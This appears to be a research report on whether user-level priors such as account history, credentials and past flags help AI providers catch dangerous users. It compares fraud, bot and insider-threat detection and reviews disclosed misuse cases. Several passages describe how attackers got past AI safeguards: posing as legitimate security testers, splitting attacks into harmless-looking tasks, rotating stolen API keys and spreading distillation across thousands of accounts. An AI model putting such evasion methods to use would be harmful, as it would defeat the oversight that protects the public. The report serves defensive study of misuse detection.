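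It could hardly have done anything else, because neither attack changed the features it used. The experiment shows that a second signal still works when attackers manipulate only the first. To test how hard account history is to manipulate, Katyal would have had to give the bots older accounts or more followers. Katyal acknowledges that bought accounts and patient "sleeper bots" would defeat these features, and Thomas and colleagues had found accounts nearly a year old on sale for four cents.

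The dataset also probably overstates how well account features would work elsewhere. People labelled the accounts by reviewing their profiles, which contain much of the information that the account-based classifier used. Nearly half of the human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, which could not yet be bought, compared with 1% of the bots. Well-known people are easier to tell from bots than ordinary users are. A bot is also by definition an unusual kind of account, whereas a dangerous AI user may have an account like anybody else's.

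Adding content to the account features still helped in Katyal's test. It raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, but at the default threshold it cut the number of humans wrongly flagged from 14 to 9 out of 416 and caught five more bots. The likelihood ratio of a flag rose from about 26 to about 42. When dangerous users are rare, that increase matters more than the small change in AUROC suggests.

### Looking for intruders and insiders

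In fraud detection, past offences usually resemble future ones closely enough to learn from. Security teams often must look for attacks nobody has seen before, so researchers proposed anomaly detection, which learns what is normal and flags departures from it. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies so rarely used this method to protect their networks when machine learning was succeeding in many other fields.

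Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, while an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and treats anything else as suspect. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, so harmless oddities are common. Errors matter more than they do in book recommendation, where a bad suggestion loses the shop almost nothing. An analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and by Axelsson's calculation most alarms are false when attacks are rare.

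Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what the operator needs to know. An operator alerted that a computer has sent an unusual amount of data still doesn't know whether someone is stealing files or backing them up. AI providers face the same gap. They can detect that a user's questions have moved from cooking to microbiology, but most people who make such a change have a new course, job or illness in the family. Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow threat and understanding it well before building a detector. For AI misuse, this favours a detector for a specific activity, such as chaining exploits, over a general score of how unusual a user is.

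The best test of user scoring on realistic data is probably PRODIGAL, a DARPA-funded research project that looked for malicious insiders in a real company. It monitored about 5,500 employees, who produced some 5.5 million recorded actions a day, including logins, emails, file copies and web visits. A separate team of experts wrote scenarios based on real insider cases and added the corresponding actions to the records of real employees with suitable roles. The researchers had to find the added actions without knowing the scenarios.

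*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reported results for two months. The planted insiders made up about 0.2% of employees, and their malicious days about 0.08% of user-days (one employee's activity on one day). The best AUROC was 0.979. Malicious user-days were up to 65 times as common among the 50 highest-ranked as in the whole dataset, but that is still only about 5%, or two or three of the 50.

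The researchers compared each employee with all employees, with colleagues in the same group, and with the employee's own behaviour on other days. The last comparison gave the best results, which fits the Coinbase finding that history is most useful as a baseline. However, the trial's design favoured this comparison, because each scenario added malicious actions to the month of someone who otherwise behaved normally. A dangerous AI user who signs up to cause harm has no such period of honest behaviour to use as a baseline.

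Goldberg, Young and colleagues, in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, extended the trial to 16 months, with 54 planted instances of 28 scenarios. The best detector changed unpredictably from month to month. Averaging a varied selection of detectors gave an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93, usually close to the score of that month's best detector. For individual scenarios the combination averaged 0.87, and it generally beat detectors designed for a particular type of insider. In two of three cases where an insider stole data through screenshots, the detector for intellectual-property thieves scored 0.47, so it ranked the thief's days slightly worse than chance. An AI provider that profiles "the bioterrorist" from a few imagined cases could have the same problem.

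In a month with about 150,000 user-days, an AUROC of 0.87 means that about 19,500 innocent days ranked above a typical malicious one. Analysts could still succeed because they needed only one good lead per insider. In October 2012, the planted cases included two groups of three employees who were secretly preparing a rival company. Malicious actions made up 0.5% to 0.6% of what each of them did that month. The best detector, identified only in hindsight, ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th, so an analyst using its list would have found both groups after reviewing 17 user-days.

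That is encouraging for review queues, because a provider doesn't have to recognise every harmful request if it can find one and then examine the whole account. But a queue for AI users has to be far more selective. PRODIGAL searched 5,500 people and had several planted targets each month, whereas a provider with 100 million users would have to search about 18,000 times as many people. PRODIGAL also had about 1,000 recorded actions a day from each employee, far more than the number of requests most people send a chatbot.

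PRODIGAL could not measure how many of its other alarms were false, because the researchers knew which days they had altered but not whether any real employee was stealing data. They could measure recall only for their own scenarios. The same limit applies to the planted test accounts described earlier. Every scenario also fitted within one calendar month, whereas about a third of known insider cases take longer, and a patient AI user might too.

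Researchers have begun to use language models for the same task. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used one model to turn each short window of a user's activity into risk scores for signs such as unusual working hours or copying to a USB drive. A second model processed the scores in order and classified each window as malicious or not. In some versions, the first model also received similar windows from the same user's past. On a standard insider-threat dataset, the best version caught 94.5% of malicious windows with a precision of 48.6%.

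This higher precision can't be meaningfully compared with PRODIGAL's 5%, because the dataset is synthetic and 46% of the test windows were malicious. Flagging every window would have given a precision of 46%. The published figures imply that the best version flagged about 86% of harmless windows, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and was almost worthless as evidence. Alghamdi and colleagues state that precision would be lower in real use. They report a correlation of 0.146 between predictions and the truth, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a second dataset, a simulated attack on a small network, the correlation was 0.004.

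The test also didn't measure whether the system could distinguish the 99 employees who did something malicious during the simulation from the other 1,901, which matters most for a user-level prior. All the windows, including the harmless ones, came from those 99 employees, so the test only measured whether the system could tell when they were acting maliciously.

Access to the user's history made one pair of models more selective. The pair wrongly flagged 3,447 of 5,161 harmless windows, down from 4,490 without the history, but it also caught fewer malicious ones, and its F1 score fell from 61.7% to 58.4%. Fewer false alarms would matter much more in a population where nearly everyone is innocent, and an F1 score from a balanced test doesn't reflect that.

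### Why fraud is the easier problem

Fraud is common enough to measure. If a card company handles 100 million payments and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, it has 100,000 frauds to learn from. It can measure its detection rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, compare groups of customers, and notice within weeks when criminals change their methods. By contrast, the AI provider in the earlier example had only five confirmed dangerous users, so the share who belonged to the riskier group could have been anywhere from 15% to 95%.

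Cardholders complain quickly about fraud, so a bank can let a doubtful payment through and soon find out whether it was fraudulent. But the harm from AI misuse would happen somewhere else, perhaps months after the conversation, and investigators might never connect it with the account. If the AI provider blocks the request, it usually won't learn whether the user was dangerous or merely curious.

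The two problems also differ in who can clear up a false alarm. When a bank suspects that a thief is using a customer's account, it can ask the customer "was this you?", and an honest answer settles the matter in seconds. When an AI provider suspects its own user, it can't rely on the user's answer, because a guilty user may lie. Banks can therefore tolerate many false alarms that an AI provider would find hard to resolve. The exception is account takeover, where the account's owner has every reason to help the provider.

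Finally, a bank knows roughly what a mistake costs. Suppose a missed fraud loses $200 and a needless block costs $5 in annoyance and staff time. The bank should block any payment with more than about a 1 in 41 chance of being fraudulent, and it can check both figures against its accounts. Credit limits cap the loss from any one customer, and the losses from many customers add up to a fairly predictable total that the bank can cover with fees. This is why a detector that misses 72% of fraud can still be a good investment. There is no such limit on a harm that might kill thousands of people, and one missed user can do more harm than the system has prevented by catching all the others.

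## Does catastrophic misuse come from users whom a prior would single out?

If a few users account for nearly all the potential harm, a provider might catch almost every dangerous user and still miss those few.

### Counting harm instead of people

Harm-weighted recall measures this difference. If user i could cause harm hᵢ, and the system catches that user with probability rᵢ, then:

harm-weighted recall = sum of hᵢrᵢ ÷ sum of hᵢ

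Suppose 95 of the 100 dangerous users in the invented population could each do 1 unit of harm, and the other five could each do 1,000. The provider catches each of the 95 with 90% probability and each of the five with 40% probability. On average, it catches 87.5% of dangerous users but only 41% of the potential harm (about 2,086 of 5,095 units).

Unequal harm isn't enough to produce this gap. The two measures are related by an identity:

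harm-weighted recall = ordinary recall + (covariance of harm and catch rate ÷ average harm)

If the provider caught both groups equally often, the covariance would be zero and the measures would agree. They differ here because the most harmful users are also the hardest to catch.

With these numbers, a fall of one percentage point in the catch rate for the five users cancels a gain of about 53 points for the other 95. So the prior in the earlier example could catch more people but less of the potential harm once the most capable users had left the riskier group.

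Averages also don't show how much depends on a few people. At a 40% catch rate, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five gets through, and even at a 90% catch rate, the chance is 41%.

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is invented, and nobody can measure the potential harm from someone who hasn't acted. But past attacks, espionage and AI misuse provide some evidence on whether the most capable people also look the safest.

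### People with good credentials

Severe harm often takes skill, patience and access to dangerous materials. People usually get the skill and access through degrees, jobs and security clearances, which also make them look trustworthy.

In the best-known example, the 2001 anthrax letters, someone posted spores to two US senators and several media organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory, had acted alone. He had made and kept the batch of spores that investigators identified as the source. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the conclusion is right, the attacker would have passed any check of employer, qualifications and professional need.

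The scientific part of the case is weaker than the Department claimed. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the anthrax having come from Ivins's flask but didn't prove that it had, partly because some of the matching mutations could have arisen independently. The Council didn't review the rest of the criminal evidence and took no position on anyone's guilt. It also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill required, and thought that preparing the anthrax could have taken from two or three days to several months. The letters are therefore poor evidence that such an attack requires rare expertise, although the attacker did need a strain of anthrax kept in laboratories.

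Investigators had used something like a prior to find suspects. They looked for scientific ability, access to the strain, links to the area where the letters were posted, suspicious behaviour and a possible motive. These criteria were a reasonable way to find biodefence researchers, but nearly all such researchers are innocent. By the Department's account, investigators scrutinised more than 1,000 people, one of whom was guilty. Steven Hatfill seemed to fit the criteria well. He had worked at the same laboratory, appeared to know how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. But biodefence researchers devise attack scenarios like this for training, and he had a persistent infection. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, but by then the public had known for years that he was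 under investigation.

Better vetting might have stopped Ivins. A court-ordered panel of experts concluded that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a clearance and working with pathogens, Lawfare reported. His record looked clean partly because background investigators didn't follow up on what he disclosed. He had named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but according to CBS News, they never interviewed her or read her records.

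An AI provider can't read psychiatric files, though, and the panel was studying a man the FBI had already identified. The panel's finding doesn't show how many harmless scientists have similar histories and would lose their jobs under a stricter rule. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people, recruited people with the expertise it needed. Masami Tsuchiya, its chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and one of the men who released the sarin was a heart surgeon. Seiichi Endo, who worked on its biological weapons, had trained in virology, though the sect's attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. These qualifications would have helped them pass a credential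 check. Their membership of the sect was a much better indicator of risk, especially after a national newspaper reported in January 1995 that police had found traces of sarin near one of its sites. But an AI provider would have had to learn about the membership from someone other than the applicants.

Espionage cases test vetting more directly, because governments investigate people before trusting them with secrets. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig found that 37% of Americans who had spied since 1990 held no security clearance, so most had been cleared. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

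This doesn't show that vetting fails. A clearance is the usual way to get access to secrets, so most spies would have one even if vetting had turned away nine out of ten people who would have spied. Judging vetting requires knowing how many spies there would have been without it. Millions of Americans hold clearances and prosecutors charge only a few people with espionage in a typical year, so the known rate among cleared people is very low. An AI provider's verified tier could likewise be much safer than the general population and still contain the users who could do the most damage.

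Ames had also worked for the CIA for about two decades before he began spying in 1985, so no check at recruitment could have detected his decision to spy. But he later bought a half-million-dollar house with cash, a conspicuous change for someone on a government salary. His case is a reason to compare trusted people with their own past behaviour rather than rely on their reputation.

### People who give themselves away

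Many attackers have nothing like Ivins's credentials. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone in the United States and Europe. About 41% had previous criminal convictions, and about 64% had told family or friends that they intended to do something of the kind. The US Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), which covers attacks in the United States from 2016 to 2020 regardless of motive, found that nearly two-thirds of the attackers had a criminal history.

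A conviction is still weak evidence. If 20% of otherwise similar people have one, a conviction has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises a prior of one in a million to about 1 in 490,000. Having no conviction lowers it to about 1 in 1.4 million. The risk therefore differs by a factor of less than three between people with and without convictions, compared with a factor of about 100 between the two groups used earlier to set thresholds.

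Telling someone about a plan is much stronger evidence. If one innocent person in 10,000 says something equally explicit, the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 6,400 and raises the same prior to about 1 in 160. The figure for innocent people is a guess, because researchers interview the families of attackers and rarely those of people who made a threat and did nothing. An AI provider learns of the statement only if the person makes it to the model, and the content classifier may then detect it without a prior. The prior helps only when the provider takes the statement into account in judging later, more ambiguous requests, as OpenAI's safety context does.

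Lone attackers also differ in how much harm they do. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had no serious criminal record. He registered a farming business, which gave him an innocent reason to buy fertiliser for his bomb. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but averages over 119 people may not describe the deadliest of them. Most of the others used guns or simple explosives, and an AI model would have helped them little.

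### Who gains most from an AI model's help?

Experts may need AI least, since a trained virologist, for example, already knows much of what a model could explain. Refusing to help an expert might therefore not prevent much harm, whereas an amateur might be unable to do anything without the model. If so, the users a provider most needs to stop are relatively unskilled, and perhaps also careless enough that the provider could identify them with a prior.

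Harm-weighted recall can account for this by counting only the harm that depends on the model's help. In the example, suppose the 95 ordinary users could do no harm without AI, while the five capable users could do some or most of their harm anyway.

| Share of the five users' harm that depends on AI | Harm-weighted recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 41% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 87.5% |

The two measures are equal only if the model accounts for a thousandth of the harm the experts could do. Even if experts could do 90% of that harm without the model, the provider would still catch less than half of the harm it could prevent. The argument from expertise therefore holds only if experts gain very little from the model, not merely less than amateurs do.

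There is also reason to think experts could gain more from a model's help than novices. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. A novice has a 10% chance of completing each step, and a model raises each chance to 50%. The novice's chance of success rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 3%. A specialist has a 90% chance on four steps but only a 10% chance on the fifth, which lies outside their field. If the model raises that chance to 50%, the specialist's chance of success rises from about 7% to 33%. The specialist gains 26 percentage points and the novice three, even though the novice's chance grows by a much larger factor, about 3,000 compared with five.

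The increase in percentage points determines how much harm a provider can prevent. If a successful attack is equally harmful whoever carries it out, novices account for most of the added risk only if they outnumber specialists by more than about eight to one. They probably do, but far fewer of them may ever attempt an attack, and nobody has good figures for the ratio or for how many would try.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that resembles the specialist. Its members were building a guided rocket and already had the hardware and relevant experience. They used Anthropic's coding tool in place of software engineers. One copy of the model wrote guidance code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success,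 and returned within hours to ask why it had failed.

The largest dataset on who benefits comes from cybersecurity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explained about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques was no better a predictor, and whether people used a chat window or a coding tool made no difference.

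The tasks users gave the model were more revealing. The 54 users who had the model help them move between machines inside a network averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Guru and colleagues concluded that the highest-risk users often look ordinary in the type and number of techniques they use, but stand out in how they get the model to carry out a whole operation.

These results weaken both simple stories, since neither experts nor amateurs clearly gained the most. But every account in the sample was malicious, so the data can't show how any feature separates dangerous users from innocent ones. The score measures how concerning the activity was, not damage. Anthropic also chose accounts it had plenty of detail about, so the sample probably leaves out skilled people who revealed little. If so, the correlation with skill could be higher among all malicious users than among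 those 832.

### Professionals, or people who look like them

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its models to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Its operators told the model they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

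A prior that accepted the group's stated profession would have made it look safer. A good identity check would have been harder to pass, though a state can afford to set up a real security firm. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which no human tester could do. This behavioural evidence became available only after the attacks had begun.

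Some attackers don't have to fake a background in security because they have a real one. In a later espionage case, Anthropic identified two operators as undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. In a separate case, a suspected member of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Bug bounties are normally a sign of honest security work.

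### Scientists who may intend no harm

Biology is harder still, because it may be unclear whether any user is dangerous. The same September 2026 report describes five cases in which researchers used Anthropic's models for work that could support biological weapons. All were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Anthropic also points out that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since a sophisticated user would hide their intent.

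Anthropic compares these cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Researchers who believed this wouldn't count as dangerous users, because they wouldn't knowingly help cause serious harm. A provider could estimate every user's intentions perfectly and still assist the programme. To prevent this, the provider would have to assess the institution and the project.

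Information about a user can justify an investigation even after a content classifier has blocked the user's requests. In one case, a classifier blocked requests involving a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models.

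A link to a state institution that Anthropic considers adversarial would have been a poor reason to ban people automatically. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity with such links, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Signs of concealment have a similar weakness. One researcher planning work on bird flu in mammals used a private email service, an automatically generated username and a server in the United States. But Anthropic doesn't serve that researcher's region, so a colleague studying crop yields would need similar tricks to get access.

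The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the company's models, but only the weakest ones, because classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. The content classifiers therefore limited the help without a prior. In two other cases, involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such research, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

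The cases don't support so strong a conclusion. A trusted-user programme would have excluded these scientists because of where they worked. It would have had more difficulty excluding someone who did the same research at a respected institution in a country Anthropic serves, a position closer to Ivins's.

### Accounts that describe somebody else

In several of the disclosed cases, the account's record belonged to a different person or covered only a small part of an operation. One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model. The attacker's tool rotated the keys to blend its traffic with that of their legitimate owners, so a prior based on those accounts would have reflected the owners' histories rather than the attacker's.

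Misuse can also be spread across many accounts that look ordinary individually. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for training their own, a practice called distillation. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a heavy user. A typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst. The pattern became clear only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts of DeepSeek, one of the three companies, also shared payment methods and had synchronised traffic.

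The fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes, all affiliations that a provider might find reassuring. Distillation doesn't itself kill anyone, and companies have far more money than most terrorists, so catastrophic misuse may not involve fraud on the same scale. But any organised attacker would have reason to prefer accounts that providers trust.

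Some people were using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic later found that DeepSeek and Moonshot were forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of an individual. Anthropic had no account for that customer, so it had nothing to base a prior on.

A Russian group building software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Those eight accounts looked harmless individually, and only their connection to the group showed that they were a risk. Links between accounts can therefore be much more informative than each account's own history.

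### A warning that led nowhere

In February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, leaving nine people dead. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to O'Leary (2026), a letter from an OpenAI vice-president to the Canadian government, an automated system had detected the account and a human reviewer had then assessed it. OpenAI didn't tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

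This is the clearest case of a dangerous person whom past flags would have singled out. But the attacker had a second account, and OpenAI failed to connect it to what it already knew about the person, despite having a system to detect people who return after a ban. It found the account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and O'Leary writes that it would now refer the original account to the police.

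Other organisations held other parts of the record. CTV News reported that police had visited the family home several times over mental-health concerns and had taken the attacker for assessment under the Mental Health Act. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. The attacker had created a simulation of a shopping mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox. These facts look alarming together, but nobody had all of them before the attack.

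We also can't infer precision from one correct flag, since most people OpenAI bans for similar reasons presumably never attack anyone. O'Leary does not claim in the letter that the model helped with the attack. The case is better evidence that disturbed people reveal themselves to chatbots than that a prior can prevent a catastrophe in which the model's help is decisive.

### What the known cases leave out

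All the AI cases are ones that somebody noticed. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It found the espionage group because the activity was sustained, so someone who needed only a few answers would have been much less likely to appear in its reports. Suppose long and short operations are equally common, and a provider detects 80% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. Eight out of nine detected operations will then be long, and the provider may wrongly conclude that dangerous users nearly always need prolonged help.

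This is the selective labelling described earlier, and it also distorts estimates of who is dangerous. In the example at the start of this section, the five most capable users make up 5% of dangerous users, but about 2% of those the provider catches and 24% of those it misses.

Selection can also bias the reports the other way, toward professionals, because companies have more reason to investigate and publicise a state-sponsored operation than an incompetent amateur whom the model refused. The prominence of professionals in the reports therefore doesn't prove that they account for most of the real risk, though it does show that they exist and that some got substantial help before anyone stopped them.

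### Which actors a prior can find

Despite these gaps, the cases differ enough for a rough answer by type of actor. In the table, the prior is based on one account's identity, affiliation and past flags.

| Type of actor | What the prior does | What would be more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive attacker who talks about violence | Informative, if the provider can connect a new account with an old one | Explicit statements and reports from people who know the attacker |
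| Careless criminal with new or previously banned accounts | Informative | Links to other accounts |
| Patient lone attacker with no record | Silent | A sudden change in what the person asks for |
| Organisation using many ordinary accounts | Silent for each account | Shared payments, timing and prompts |
| Attacker using stolen access | Misleading, because the record is the victim's | A departure from the owner's usual behaviour |
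| State operator posing as a professional | Misleading if the provider believes the claim | Outside confirmation of the job, and the pace of activity |
| Specialist with genuine credentials | Misleading if it loosens safeguards for dangerous work | The project, the institution and the content itself |
| Researcher unaware of a programme's purpose | Silent about the danger, because the person intends no harm | The institution's purpose |

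A correctly calibrated prior can still be misleading about specialists. Suppose one careless new user in 20,000 is dangerous and could do 1 unit of harm, while one credentialed specialist in 2 million is dangerous and could do 1,000 units. The specialist is 100 times less likely to be dangerous, but the expected harm per specialist is ten times higher. A provider that loosened its safeguards for specialists because of the lower probability would give more leeway to the group with the higher expected harm.

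## Which ways of using a prior still work when it may be wrong or manipulated?

A provider that distrusts its prior can still use it if it limits how much the prior can affect decisions. A good limit keeps most of the gain when the prior is accurate and loses little when dangerous users have learned to look ordinary.

### One-way rules and caps

Under a one-way rule, signals that are easy to manipulate can tighten a user's safeguards but never loosen them. If a user shares a payment card with a banned account, the provider lowers the classifier's threshold for that user. The provider doesn't raise the threshold for an old account with a clean record, because anyone can buy one.

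A cap limits how far the prior can move the odds in either direction. In the two-group example, the prior odds in the riskier group are 99 times those in the other group, a difference of about 4.6 in log-odds. Suppose the provider caps the difference at a factor of 10, or 2.3 in log-odds. With the weak classifier and the same false-flag budget, the riskier group's threshold rises from 1.72 to 2.35, and the other group's falls from 3.25 to 3.12.

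The table compares these designs. In the one-way rows, the riskier group keeps its lower threshold, but everyone else stays at the single threshold of 3.09.

| Design | Caught if 50 of the 100 dangerous users are in the riskier group | Caught if only 1 is | Innocent users flagged | Share of the riskier group's innocent members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 46 | 46 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
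| Full prior | 65 | 41 | 100,000 | 4.3% |
| Capped prior | 60 | 46 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| One-way prior | 68 | 47 | 142,000 | 4.3% |
| One-way and capped | 60 | 47 | 108,000 | 0.9% |

The cap keeps about 70% of the gain from an accurate prior. When the prior is manipulated, the cap reduces the loss from more than five dangerous users to less than one. This works because the first flags a provider shifts into the riskier group catch many more people than they would elsewhere, while the last ones add almost nothing. The cap also leaves most of the group's innocent members unflagged.

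The one-way prior seems to beat a single threshold in both cases, but it flags 42,000 more innocent people. A single threshold allowed the same 142,000 false flags would catch 51 dangerous users wherever they are, four more than the one-way prior catches when it is manipulated. Adding the cap removes this disadvantage, because a single threshold with 108,000 false flags would catch only 47.

Caps are useful for signals of uncertain value, but if a provider has confirmed that a new account belongs to someone it banned for planning an attack, it has no reason to cap the effect of that evidence at a factor of 10.

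The best evidence on the downsides of one-way rules comes from malware detection. Attackers often disguise a malicious app by adding harmless code to it, much as a dangerous user might add harmless conversations to an account. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built an Android malware detector in which adding code to an app can never lower its score. Without this restriction, an attacker who knew the model could disguise 96.5% of the malicious apps it had caught, compared with none when the restriction was in place.

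But the restricted detector could no longer count harmless features as evidence of innocence. Its F1 score on undisguised apps fell from 48.1% to 38.4%, a relative loss of 20%. One-way versions of three other detectors lost between 23% and 65%. Herzog and colleagues considered only attackers who add features. A user can also remove bad signals by opening a new account. A one-way rule can't prevent that, and only ensures that the new account is treated no better than a stranger's.

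*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) identifies two ways to build a detector that attackers can't fool. One is to use only features that are hard to change, which works with any classifier. The other is to use features that attackers can only increase, and to ensure that an increase never lowers the malware score. A provider could combine the two by letting signals that are hard to change loosen or tighten the threshold, while signals that are easy to change can only tighten it.

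In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) tested similar limits on accounts in a Twitter spam dataset. They trained classifiers and proved that each one obeyed its limit for every possible input. One limit capped how far a feature that spammers can easily change, such as the number of tweets, could move the score. Another ensured that an account rated at least 98% likely to be spam stayed flagged if its owner changed any single feature of this kind.

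| Classifier | Spam accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Existing one-way method | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Cap on cheap features | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| Protection for confident flags | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Five limits together | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Even with all five limits, the likelihood ratio of a flag fell only from about 38 to 34. One of the limits, called redundancy, forces a spammer to change at least two kinds of easily altered features to escape a confident flag. A provider could similarly require two unrelated proofs before it loosens anything.

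Deciding which signals are cheap is the hard part. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts, Chen and colleagues found that accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts with longer names. They therefore treated a longer name as cheap and a very short one as costly. They left account age off their list of cheap features, although Thomas and colleagues had bought accounts nearly a year old for four cents. A provider would have to check such prices regularly, since a costly signal may become cheap within a year.

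### A floor for the gravest content

If a provider caps the prior's influence, strong enough evidence in the content triggers the safeguards whoever sent it. If the provider normally acts at a likelihood ratio of 100 and the prior can change this by at most a factor of 10, any content with a ratio above 1,000 triggers them. For the most dangerous content, such as instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, a provider can also set a fixed floor, so that no prior makes the safeguards looser than they are for a stranger. Wybitul's rule of refusing plainly harmful requests from everyone is such a floor.

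In the earlier example, a provider that trusted its verified users too much required a likelihood ratio of 1,000 before acting on them, and caught only 21% of the dangerous people in that tier. Requiring a ratio of no more than 100, as for strangers, would raise this to 49%. The gain matters most for genuine specialists.

The floor causes more honest specialists to be flagged. Suppose the tier has 100,000 innocent members, whose work gives them scores one standard deviation above those of other innocent users. The floor raises the number flagged from about 250 to about 2,100. A provider should therefore reserve floors for content that few honest people need. A floor also won't catch a grave request split into ordinary questions, because it applies only when the classifier recognises the content.

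### Random checks and the inspection game

Dangerous users can plan around any fixed rule about whom reviewers check. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and another person decides whether to break a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport as an example.

Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. If inspectors checked nobody, passengers would stop paying. If they checked everybody, all passengers would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines to cover their wages, so the operator would want to check fewer people. Neither extreme is stable. With checks at random with probability p, a passenger without a ticket expects to pay p × €60. This equals the fare when p is 5%, so in equilibrium:

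probability of a check = fare ÷ fine

The share of passengers who don't pay settles at the level where checks break even. If each check costs €1, that is one passenger in 60.

Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly fitted the formula for checks, but the inspectors recovered only about half their cost. One likely reason is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them.

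In the same way, a review deters a dangerous user only if it is likely enough to catch them:

probability of being caught > gain from success ÷ (gain from success + penalty)

A fraudster who hopes to make $200 and risks losing only a $20 account will try unless the chance of being caught exceeds 91%. If the penalty is a prosecution that the fraudster would pay $20,000 to avoid, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to deter them. For someone determined to commit mass murder, the gain may outweigh any penalty, so random checks would have to catch that person rather than deter them.

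Targets that matter more should also get more protection, but not all of it. Suppose police have one patrol for two airport terminals, and an attacker gains 3 from an unguarded attack on terminal A, 1 from an unguarded attack on B, and nothing from a guarded one. If the police always guard A, the attacker goes to B and gains 1. If they divide their time equally, the attacker goes to A and gains 1.5 on average. The police do best by guarding A 75% of the time and B 25%, because the attacker then gains only 0.75 on average at either terminal.

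Los Angeles airport has used a larger version of this calculation since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program police use to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints and send bomb-sniffing dogs. ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to a set of probabilities and attackers observe those probabilities before choosing a target. It also allows for several types of attacker, because the police don't know which type they face.

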